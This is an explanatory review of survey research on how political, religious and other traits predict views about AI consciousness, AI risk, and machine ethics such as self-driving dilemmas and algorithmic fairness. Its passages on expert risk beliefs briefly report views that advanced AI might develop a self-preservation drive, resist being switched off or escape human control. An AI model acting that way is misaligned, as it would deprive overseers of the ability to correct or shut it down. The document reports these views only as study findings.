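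The public's answers matter more for what happens next. Suppose a panel of neuroscientists and philosophers announced that some AI system probably felt pain. These results suggest that Americans on the right would give the panel's opinion less weight than Americans on the left would. The two sides could then disagree about a fact even though their forecasts about it had not detectably differed. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, a paper that Google DeepMind published in June 2026, argues that disputes about whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve, and could lead to moral and political disagreement about how to treat them. It proposes continuing public deliberation, in the hope that people who disagree about consciousness can still find some common ground. Deliberation requires less of people than deferring to a panel does, so it may suit a public that doesn't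 agree on whom to trust.

### Philosophers and religion

In October and November 2020, the PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about both their politics and which kinds of being include some conscious members. Of the roughly 1,090 who answered the consciousness question, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 26.8% rejected it or leaned against it. By comparison, 34.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that some flies are conscious, and 65.3% did so for fish. Only 3.4% thought that any AI system of the time was conscious. In the same survey, 53.0% favoured socialism and 29.5% capitalism.

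Those totals can't show whether the socialists were the ones who expected conscious machines. The organisers published the strongest correlations between answers, and this pair is not among those above 0.43. The link is therefore not very close, but the correlation could still be 0.2 or 0.3, which would be stronger than the one the researchers' answers about legal protection seem to imply.

Religion had a clearer connection with views of the mind. Belief in God had a correlation of −0.52 with physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. A politically divisive opinion, that abortion in the first trimester is permissible, had a correlation of 0.43 with physicalism and −0.65 with belief in God. So philosophers who accept abortion are more often physicalists, but they are also more often atheists, and the second fact might explain the first. A partial correlation estimates how much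 of the link survives among people with the same view about God:

(0.43 − 0.65 × 0.52) ÷ √((1 − 0.65²) × (1 − 0.52²)) ≈ 0.14

Most of the link disappears after controlling for religion. The estimate is rough because the three correlations come from overlapping but different sets of respondents. Still, it shows how a political opinion can appear to predict a theory of the mind mainly because both are related to religion.

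Physicalism does not settle whether a machine could feel, since a physicalist may believe that only living tissue can produce experience. A third of the philosophers who answered a question on theories of consciousness were functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. That view allows for conscious machines, and it correlated with physicalism at 0.45. If philosophers on the right are more often religious, one would expect that alone to make them more doubtful about machine minds. But the political differences that Dreksler and colleagues found over protection remained when they held religiosity constant in their regressions.

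Philosophers' opinions are hard to predict from one another. The PhilPapers organisers calculated how much of the variation in all other answers each answer could explain. Answers about God and physicalism explained the most, at 3.5% each, while answers about capitalism and socialism explained less than 2%.

Psychological traits might also predict philosophers' views. Yaden and Anderson gave 314 philosophers, 264 of them professors, questions based on the PhilPapers survey, along with measures of personality, well-being, mental health, numeracy and life experiences. They also recorded political views. *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists age, gender, relationship status and income among the characteristics for which they found no correlation. Yaden and Anderson used a strict significance threshold so that the correlations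 they reported would be more likely to hold up in other samples, but a strict threshold also misses weak effects. At a threshold of one in a thousand, for instance, a correlation among 314 people has to reach about 0.19. A political effect as small as the one among AI researchers, where the minimum detectable slope corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, would fall below that threshold.

Published scholarship gives a different view of expert opinion. Dreksler and colleagues describe a review by Harris and Anthis, who scored 192 academic articles for how far they supported giving moral consideration to artificial entities. The articles leaned towards the view that some such entities may warrant it in future. But Harris and Anthis acknowledged that their search could have missed the most dismissive work, and scholars who think the idea is silly have little reason to write a paper about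 it. The average article may therefore be more supportive of protecting artificial minds than the average expert is, regardless of political views.

### The public's moral circle

Psychologists have studied the broader question of whether ideology predicts how widely members of the public extend moral concern. In seven studies reported in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019), Adam Waytz and colleagues found that liberals expressed more concern than conservatives did for friends relative to family, for the world relative to their own country, and for nonhumans relative to humans. The pattern also appeared with simple shapes that stood for loose or tight social circles, which suggests that it isn't just a by-product of policy opinions.

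These comparisons show only how people divide their concern, so a conservative who gives a larger share of it to family and country may have just as much of it in total. For an artificial mind, the share may matter more than the total, since protecting one could require people to give something up. Waytz's findings would lead one to expect the 2024 survey's result that people further right are less willing to protect an AI with subjective experience, but they don't explain why people on the right were more protective of businesses, which aren't human either. People may think of a business as its owners, workers and customers. Or support for business may simply be part of being on the right, and have little to do with how wide anyone's moral circle is.

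Surveys about AI have so far revealed more about overall opinion than about who holds which view. The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey tracks how Americans perceive different kinds of AI over time. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement from May to July 2023 that added questions about AI sentience, safety and regulation. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses the 2023 AIMS data and concludes that people broadly agree sentient AIs would deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans. It describes research on which demographic groups hold such views as "either scant or lacking", and warns that an earlier Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, had failed to replicate.

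That shortage makes it difficult to rank politics against other predictors. Diet and concern for animals are obvious candidates, because someone who gives up meat for the sake of animals has already accepted that people can have obligations to a nonhuman mind. Dreksler and colleagues left both out of their regressions. Their survey did ask whether society should protect animals' welfare for its own sake, but 91% of each group agreed, so the question does little to distinguish respondents. A question about what they had given up for animals would distinguish them better. If vegetarians are more protective of artificial minds and also lean left, some of the apparent effect of politics might come from a more specific belief about nonhuman suffering.

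Religiosity, which was also included in the regressions, had less consistent effects than politics. More religious researchers were slightly less inclined to say that an AI with subjective experience should have the same respect and treatment as other people. They were also more likely to want governments to encourage the development of such systems, whereas more religious members of the public were more likely to want governments to regulate or ban them. The two groups may differ because religion goes with different attitudes to technology among people who build it, or in the many countries the researchers come from. One of the two results could also be due to chance, since there were dozens of tests with no correction for multiple comparisons.

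How often people use AI may matter as much as their ideology. In the public sample, people who used generative AI more often were more supportive of legal protection, respect and care for an AI with subjective experience, and of protecting its welfare. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* suggests this could happen because some people form emotional bonds with AI systems and come to think of them as conscious. The 2024 results only partly fit this explanation, because frequent users in the public sample didn't expect machine experience significantly sooner than less frequent users did. The survey also counted image generators as generative AI, and few people form emotional bonds with those. It is just as possible that people who already liked the technology both used it more and were more protective of it.

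If using chatbots does change attitudes, differences between left and right could shrink as everyone starts to use them. They could also grow if parties take opposing positions on legal personhood for AI. Opinions on AI personhood seem fairly easy to change. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes a 2020 experiment in which respondents were told about nonhuman entities with legal personhood, such as corporations and, in some countries, nature. Of those who had opposed personhood for AI, 16.6% changed their minds. The corporate example might work particularly well on people on the right, given their support for protecting businesses. A future survey could test this by varying the example and asking about politics.

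## What predicts how much danger an AI researcher sees?

A large survey found that in the United States in 2022, conservative AI researchers thought social harms such as inequality and lost jobs were slightly less likely than liberal ones did. Nobody seems to have published the same test for existential risk, the subject of the best-known disagreements among experts. In other studies, concern about extinction seems more closely related to researchers' beliefs about what kind of thing AI is than to their employer, their discipline or how much they have read about AI safety.

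### Politics and social harms

For the doctoral dissertation *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed researchers at US institutions who had published on AI. The survey ran in March and April 2022 and went to almost 30,000 people. About 8% responded, and the analysis covers 2,199 of them. They rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao measured perceived risk by averaging the ratings for four effects: worsening social inequalities, giving some people too much power, threatening personal liberties and displacing workers. The measure of perceived benefit combined four others: strengthening the US economy, increasing national security, improving people's health and helping to fight terrorism.

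Respondents also placed themselves on two five-point scales from liberal to conservative, averaging 2.6 on economic issues and 2.2 on social issues, both on the liberal side. The table shows how strongly several characteristics predicted perceived risk and benefit when Bao held the others constant. Each number is a standardised coefficient, which is how many standard deviations the answer changes when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation.

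| Characteristic | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Social conservatism | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Belief that scientists know best what is good for the public | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Belief that science is the best way of knowing | none detected | 0.22 |
| Attention to political news | 0.16 | none detected |
| Attention to science news | 0.07 | 0.06 |
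| Age | −0.09 | none detected |
| Being male | none detected | 0.08 |

The political differences are real but small. A researcher at 4 on both political scales would score about 0.4 points lower on the seven-point risk measure than a similar researcher at 2 on both. Together the two scales account for roughly 2.5% of the variation in perceived risk, and everything Bao measured accounts for about 10%. Following political news was a stronger predictor than either political scale. But people's politics influence what news they follow, so politics may affect perceived risk partly through news attention. If so, holding news attention constant hides part of the effect of politics.

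These questions were about how likely something is, so the result seems to show politics affecting factual judgement. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues did not detect this in forecasts of machine experience, but the two findings don't really conflict, because Bao's sample was several times larger and could detect much weaker effects. However, some of Bao's questions also contain a value judgement. Two researchers might expect the same companies to gain the same amount of power but disagree about whether it is "too much".

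The list of harms may also have favoured a liberal answer. Inequality and powerful elites are familiar concerns of the American left, and national security and counterterrorism are familiar priorities of the right. Bao also asked whether AI would "change what it means to be human", which might worry a religious conservative more than a secular liberal. Bao dropped that item from the analysis because the answers did not fit cleanly with the other risks. A survey that asked about, say, the decline of religious belief or a Chinese lead in AI weapons might have found conservatives more worried than liberals.

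Bao also sorted respondents into classes according to their pattern of answers. The 21% in the sceptical class, who saw high risks and fairly low benefits, were the most liberal. The 23% in the supportive class, who saw high benefits and low risks, were among the most conservative, although their average positions were still slightly left of centre. However, the biggest class, at 41%, saw about as much risk as the sceptics did and had close to average politics. What distinguished the liberal sceptics from this group was that they expected less good from AI, especially for security. The boundaries between the classes are approximate. In a 2025 journal version of the research, the sceptical class was only 9.5% of the sample, according to a summary by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

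### Two figures about extinction

The two most discussed surveys of AI researchers' views on human extinction seem to contradict each other. In one, half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more, while in the other only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation, which surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading publication venues in October 2023. In one version of the question, respondents estimated how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other versions limited the period to a hundred years or specified that people had lost control of the AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. AI Impacts had already obtained a median of 5% for a similar question in 2016.

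Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the survey did not say how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism.

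Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The fuller reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is mainly about who answered. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

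This is a good defence against the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but a weaker defence of the wording, because a representative sample can still give answers that depend on the question. AI Impacts itself describes an experiment in which people's extinction estimates fell by a factor of almost a million after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts reasonably notes that it knows of only one such result, and that many of its own respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. The survey shows that many researchers did not dismiss the danger in 2023. It is much less reliable as a measurement of the danger, and AI Impacts also says that the forecasts are rough.

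The 3% measures how often AI researchers mentioned existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) included this question in a survey in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260 responses. They read the 3,718 written answers to the question and gave each one up to three labels. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

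A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. So the 3% is not the share who believe in existential risk, or even the share who worry about it. The existential-risk label was also narrow. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1.0% the loss of human agency. If no answer had more than one of these labels, worries of this general kind would total 12%. Karanam, who did most of the labelling for the UCL team, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because more people mentioned control or alignment.

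The two teams also criticise each other's methods. AI Impacts gives a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at 7.6%. The higher UCL figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited, while the lower one counts only the 4,260 usable responses (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain they are.

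This reflects a difference in priorities. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and it asked a question that nearly everyone had to answer with a probability of catastrophe. The UCL team recommends that policymakers work on the social risks already causing public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks", and it asked for a single greatest worry, which makes respondents less likely to name a severe but improbable danger. Each team's choice of question was enough to produce a headline that suited its priorities, without anyone distorting an answer.

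### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Researchers who dismiss catastrophic risk might not know the arguments for it. Field favours this explanation, and found that experts' beliefs fell into two groups. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, a set of beliefs Field calls "AI as controllable tool". People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent".

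Field found the bundles by correlating answers to pairs of statements. These correlations don't show that experts fall into two groups, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views. Some 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have held a mixture of the two views.

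Researchers who held the tool view tended to know less about AI safety terms. One such term was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term well or fairly well (the paper's abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, which was larger). Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with this term, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

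Still, the link between familiarity and concern is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. A few safety researchers could have produced much of that correlation. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. If they were two points more familiar with the term than everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4, their lower belief that the risks are overstated would create a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

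Field also tried to change respondents' minds by having them read one of four passages, chosen at random: an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that seeing the arguments would be enough to make researchers worry.

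The AI Impacts survey is stronger evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity is the main reason for low concern. Among respondents who said they had thought a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. If unfamiliarity were the main reason, their median should have been lower. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Field could still be right about some people, because someone can think about a topic without knowing its technical terms.

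### Discipline, employer and country

A researcher's discipline made little difference to perceived social harms. Bao found that life scientists who worked with AI saw slightly lower risks and benefits than computer scientists did. Social scientists and physical scientists did not differ detectably from computer scientists. Researchers who had collaborated with a wider range of disciplines saw slightly less risk, although Bao had predicted the opposite. Together, these professional characteristics added only 0.7% to the explained variation in perceived risk.

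The share of researchers who named existential risk in the UCL survey, 3% overall, was about the same in universities and industry. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks and to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%), and almost none of them named the environment. In Field's survey, industry staff agreed slightly more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the industry group seems to have contained about 14 people. Employers have obvious reasons to influence what their staff say about danger, but none of these surveys can separate that influence from researchers' choice of employer, because a researcher who expects a catastrophe may refuse to work for a company that they think is causing it.

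National background may matter more. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machines to match humans sooner and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. They were also less likely to take part, so a more representative survey would probably have found more concern. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in the UK with those elsewhere and found no substantial differences on major issues. But comparing the UK with the other 91 countries in the sample could easily miss a difference between Asia and the West, and people do not always work in the country where they were educated.

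Gender is related to which dangers researchers name. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Women in the AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Neither result is much evidence about whether women and men differ on the risk of extinction.

In the UCL survey, the clearest predictor of concern about extinction was the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Of the researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that it was inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

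This explains less than it seems to. Someone who thinks AGI will never exist has little reason to fear that it will escape control, so the belief and the worry are partly the same opinion. Field's bundles have the same problem, since saying that experts are unconcerned because they see AI as a controllable tool is close to saying that they are unconcerned because they don't think it will get out of control. It is harder to explain why equally well-informed people see AI so differently.

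### Experts against forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to answer this question by having people who disagreed argue with one another. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events in the near future. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and the debate barely brought their beliefs closer together.

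In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and chose them because they disagreed strongly. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The Institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

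A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. To raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20%, evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe were coming than if it were not. The same evidence would raise the concerned group's estimate from 20% to about 98%, so the two sides would still disagree.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Even one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. Neither side moved far towards the other during the project. According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), they disagreed about the long-term future of AI and, more fundamentally, about who had the burden of proof, and not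 because they lacked information or exposure to opposing arguments.

The two sides could read the same research and keep their views because they might disagree about which claim needs evidence. One side might see human extinction as an extraordinary claim and put its probability near zero until there is evidence of danger. The other might think that building something smarter than people is extraordinary in itself, and wait for evidence that it is safe.

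The Institute chose only twenty-two people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided the field is. The project also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of outlook, because the sceptics were mostly forecasters and the concerned participants were all specialists. People who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and people who forecast as a hobby learn that dramatic predictions usually fail.

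### How the forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI progress. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall by mid-2025.

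Both groups had thought the AI progress that actually occurred was unlikely, but the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were further off. Experts had given it an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Longterm Wiki.

This counts against one reason for scepticism, the expectation that AI would improve slowly, but much less against the others. LeCun, for example, expects machines to surpass people eventually but still thinks people will be able to control them. A forecaster who misjudges how soon an AI will pass a mathematics test can still be right about whether it will kill anyone. The scores are most useful as a warning against treating dramatic change as unlikely until it happens, a habit that had worked well for superforecasters on other subjects but badly on this one.

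Scores like these could also reveal political bias if participants reported their politics. But the published comparisons are between experts and superforecasters, so they can't show whether politics made either group less accurate.

### Is a worldview an ideology under another name?

"Worldview" has become the usual explanation for disagreement that other factors don't explain. Field applies the term to the views of AI as a tool and as an agent, and the Forecasting Research Institute applies it to differences over the burden of proof. If these worldviews are really political ideologies, politics would have a large influence on expert judgement, which surveys of AI researchers have missed because they didn't ask about politics.

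These worldviews resemble ideologies in form because each is a connected set of beliefs that persists despite opposing evidence, and people with different worldviews interpret the same event differently. Some of Field's respondents also wrote comments that sound political. One said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while enemy nations overtook it.

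The content of the arguments is a better test than their form, and it varies with the danger being discussed. Koçak and colleagues used the same method to compare arguments about extinction, employment and human relationships. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over design and emergence. Optimists tended to argue that engineers design AI and can therefore decide what drives it has, or that there is no believable near-term path to superintelligence. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. This disagreement is close to Field's distinction between tools and agents. Neither socialism nor conservatism has a traditional position on whether goals emerge in trained networks, so ordinary left-right politics gives a person no reason to take either side.

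Politics may matter more in disagreements about employment. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs but disagree on questions such as whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without deliberate policy. These count as causal questions, but people on the left and right have argued about them for generations in connection with trade, taxes and earlier machines. Only 7% of the root disagreements about employment were about values, and 48% were forecasts, but a speaker's politics might predict several of those forecasts. This fits Bao's survey, in which politics predicted researchers' answers about harms such as inequality and displaced workers.

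Arguments about AI and human relationships involved values more openly. Evaluative disagreements made up 33% of the total, compared with the 26% expected from how often speakers made evaluative claims. The debate was small, so this difference could be due to chance. On existential risk, evaluative disagreements made up 11% of root disagreements, below the expected 17%. Koçak and colleagues take the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that the conflict over AI risk is not mainly moral.

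The burden of proof complicates that conclusion. It affects what people do with a probability estimate and how much evidence they want before they call something a danger, which is the problem of inductive risk. It should not affect an honest estimate itself. People arguing about the burden of proof can therefore seem to disagree about causes when they actually disagree about values.

Even those values do not line up neatly with left and right. Environmentalists often say that a company should have to prove its product safe before selling it, and free-market conservatives often say that the government should have to prove harm before banning it. That analogy would place concern about AI on the left, but traditional conservatives have long held that anyone who wants to overturn a way of life that works must justify doing so, and the founders of AI companies have announced some of the biggest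 plans to overturn one. A conservative could therefore reach the concerned group's position without relying on left-wing ideas.

Field's data are also weak, indirect evidence that the tool and agent views are not simply right and left under other names. In that survey, 57% agreed that some AIs may be moral patients, with a welfare of their own that people should care about, and agreement had very little correlation with beliefs about risk. Among Dreksler and colleagues' researchers, politics slightly predicted willingness to protect an AI that could feel. If the tool and agent views were just right and left, people with the agent view should therefore have been somewhat more inclined to see AIs as moral patients. The evidence is weak because the political effect was so small that Field's survey of 111 people would probably have missed it.

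On present evidence, worldviews about AI overlap with political ideology on economic and social dangers, but seem largely separate from it on loss of control. The second conclusion is based on the content of arguments, because nobody has measured the correlation. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts of identity and value. Most of these surveys took place between 2022 and 2024, so they could have missed such a change. Adding one question about political position to a survey the size of AI Impacts' would show whether it has happened. With 2,778 respondents, the survey could detect a correlation as small as 0.04.

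## Do political and moral values predict how people want machines to behave?

In the studies so far, people's politics only weakly predicts how they want machines to behave. The link is clearest when a machine's task involves something that left and right already argue about. Whether AI will escape human control is a question of fact, but machine ethics is about choosing rules, such as whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Values are a proper basis for those rules, so a political disagreement about them doesn't mean that anyone has reasoned badly. It does matter whose values the rules reflect and how closely those values follow political lines.

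### Which values people pick

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three groups in the United States: a sample of 743 people that matched the census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140. Respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values, such as safety, privacy, fairness and human autonomy. They then rated values in particular settings, such as a bank screening loan applicants or a clinic diagnosing patients. Finally, they said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

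Respondents picked five values out of 12. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers largely agreed. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. But when practitioners rated values one at a time, they rated most of them, including fairness, lower than the public did. The two results are compatible because only the picking task forced people to compare values.

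Political leaning predicted views on fairness in particular. Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to pick fairness, and 15.5% more likely to put it ahead of performance. They also tended to put it ahead of privacy. Politics made no detectable difference in the three conflicts that didn't involve fairness, such as safety versus autonomy.

About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap between the two groups' views on fairness. Recruitment may explain some of the rest, because most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter and may differ from colleagues who did not.

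Politics predicted whether people put fairness ahead of performance better than experience of discrimination or knowledge of machine learning did. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness, and people who knew machine learning were no more likely to choose performance. But politics, the other personal characteristics and the setting together accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's choices. Preferences also differed by setting, with respondents favouring performance for diagnosing patients and recommending films, and fairness for approving loans and matching advertisements to viewers.

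### Fairness to whom?

The survey described a fair system as one that treats everyone equally and doesn't reinforce biases or stereotypes. People can accept that description and still disagree about whether a system should make up for past discrimination.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,193 US residents. In one, participants read about an algorithm that helped companies decide whom to interview; in the other, it helped courts decide whom to release on bail. Participants were randomly assigned to learn that the algorithm treated all groups equally, favoured groups that had historically suffered discrimination, or favoured historically privileged groups, or to learn nothing about whom it favoured. Everyone then rated how fair and objective it was and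 how much they trusted and supported it.

| Algorithm | Link with politics in hiring | Link with politics in bail |
|---|---|---|
| Treats groups equally | None detected | None detected |
| Favours historically privileged groups | Liberals more negative | Liberals more negative |
| Favours historically marginalised groups | Liberals more trusting and supportive | None detected |

People across the political spectrum liked the equal-treatment algorithm and disliked the one that favoured the privileged. Liberals rated a hiring algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as the equal-treatment one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the one that favoured the privileged. Even this political difference was modest. The type of algorithm accounted for roughly 14% to 19% of the variation in ratings of hiring algorithms, and political differences in reactions to each type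 accounted for another 2% or 3%. For bail algorithms, race predicted ratings better than politics did, with white participants rating the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups lower than other participants did.

This disagreement is about facts as well as values. When Lima and colleagues asked which groups had been historically marginalised, liberals were more likely to name racial minorities and LGBTQ+ people. Someone who thinks no group has been held back will naturally see an algorithm that favours one as favouritism. However, telling some participants beforehand that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust made no detectable difference to their ratings. Those participants may not have believed it, or they may have believed it and still rejected the remedy.

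### Whom should a car spare?

The best-known study of public opinion on machine ethics is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used a website to show visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and visitors chose the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The site varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were humans or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the site combined these factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared.

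Visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones, which means they spared the young about three times out of four when choosing only between the two.

Almost 493,000 visitors also answered optional questions about their age, gender, education, income, religion and politics. When Awad and colleagues analysed all six characteristics together, none of them changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. Gender and religiosity had the most notable effects. Progressives and conservatives agreed on the direction of every preference and differed only in its strength. This agreement may be unsurprising for most of the dilemmas, which political parties don't dispute, but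 the effect of political views was also small for choices closer to ordinary politics, such as between an executive and a homeless person or between a law-abiding pedestrian and a jaywalker.

The study may understate the role of politics. It pooled visitors from around the world, which could have hidden a stronger link within one country. Visitors also answered the political questions after the dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues warn that the dilemmas could have influenced those answers, although they think the risk is low. Finally, the visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

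Differences between countries were clearer. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their average preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. People in more economically unequal countries more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters, and people in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Countries that were culturally further from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their moral choices (correlation 0.49).

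Where people live therefore probably matters more than their politics, but these figures can't show how much more. National averages remove individual differences, so correlations among countries tend to look much stronger than those among people.

Experts and the public can also disagree about such rules without dividing into left and right. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features, including age. This conflicts with the preference for sparing younger people, which is one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data and is shared by progressives and conservatives.

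### Trusting machines with serious tasks

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 people in an online sample how comfortable they would be relying on AI. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars, even after controlling for age, gender, income and education. On its own, conservatism accounted for about 1% of the variation in comfort with medical AI and 4% with driverless cars. More conservative people also thought these uses were riskier, which could explain their discomfort, although a correlation can't show that it does.

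A second study asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatism predicted lower trust only for tasks with serious consequences, and the effect was small (standardised slope −0.04). In a third study, 502 people considered either a driverless car or a music recommender. More conservative people saw more risk in the car but not in the recommender.

Bao found the opposite among AI researchers, with conservatives seeing slightly less risk of social harms. Both results can be true, because a misdiagnosis is a different kind of danger from a more unequal society, and people who build AI may not react to AI as other people do. Together they show that conservatism doesn't go with the same attitude to AI in every group and for every danger.

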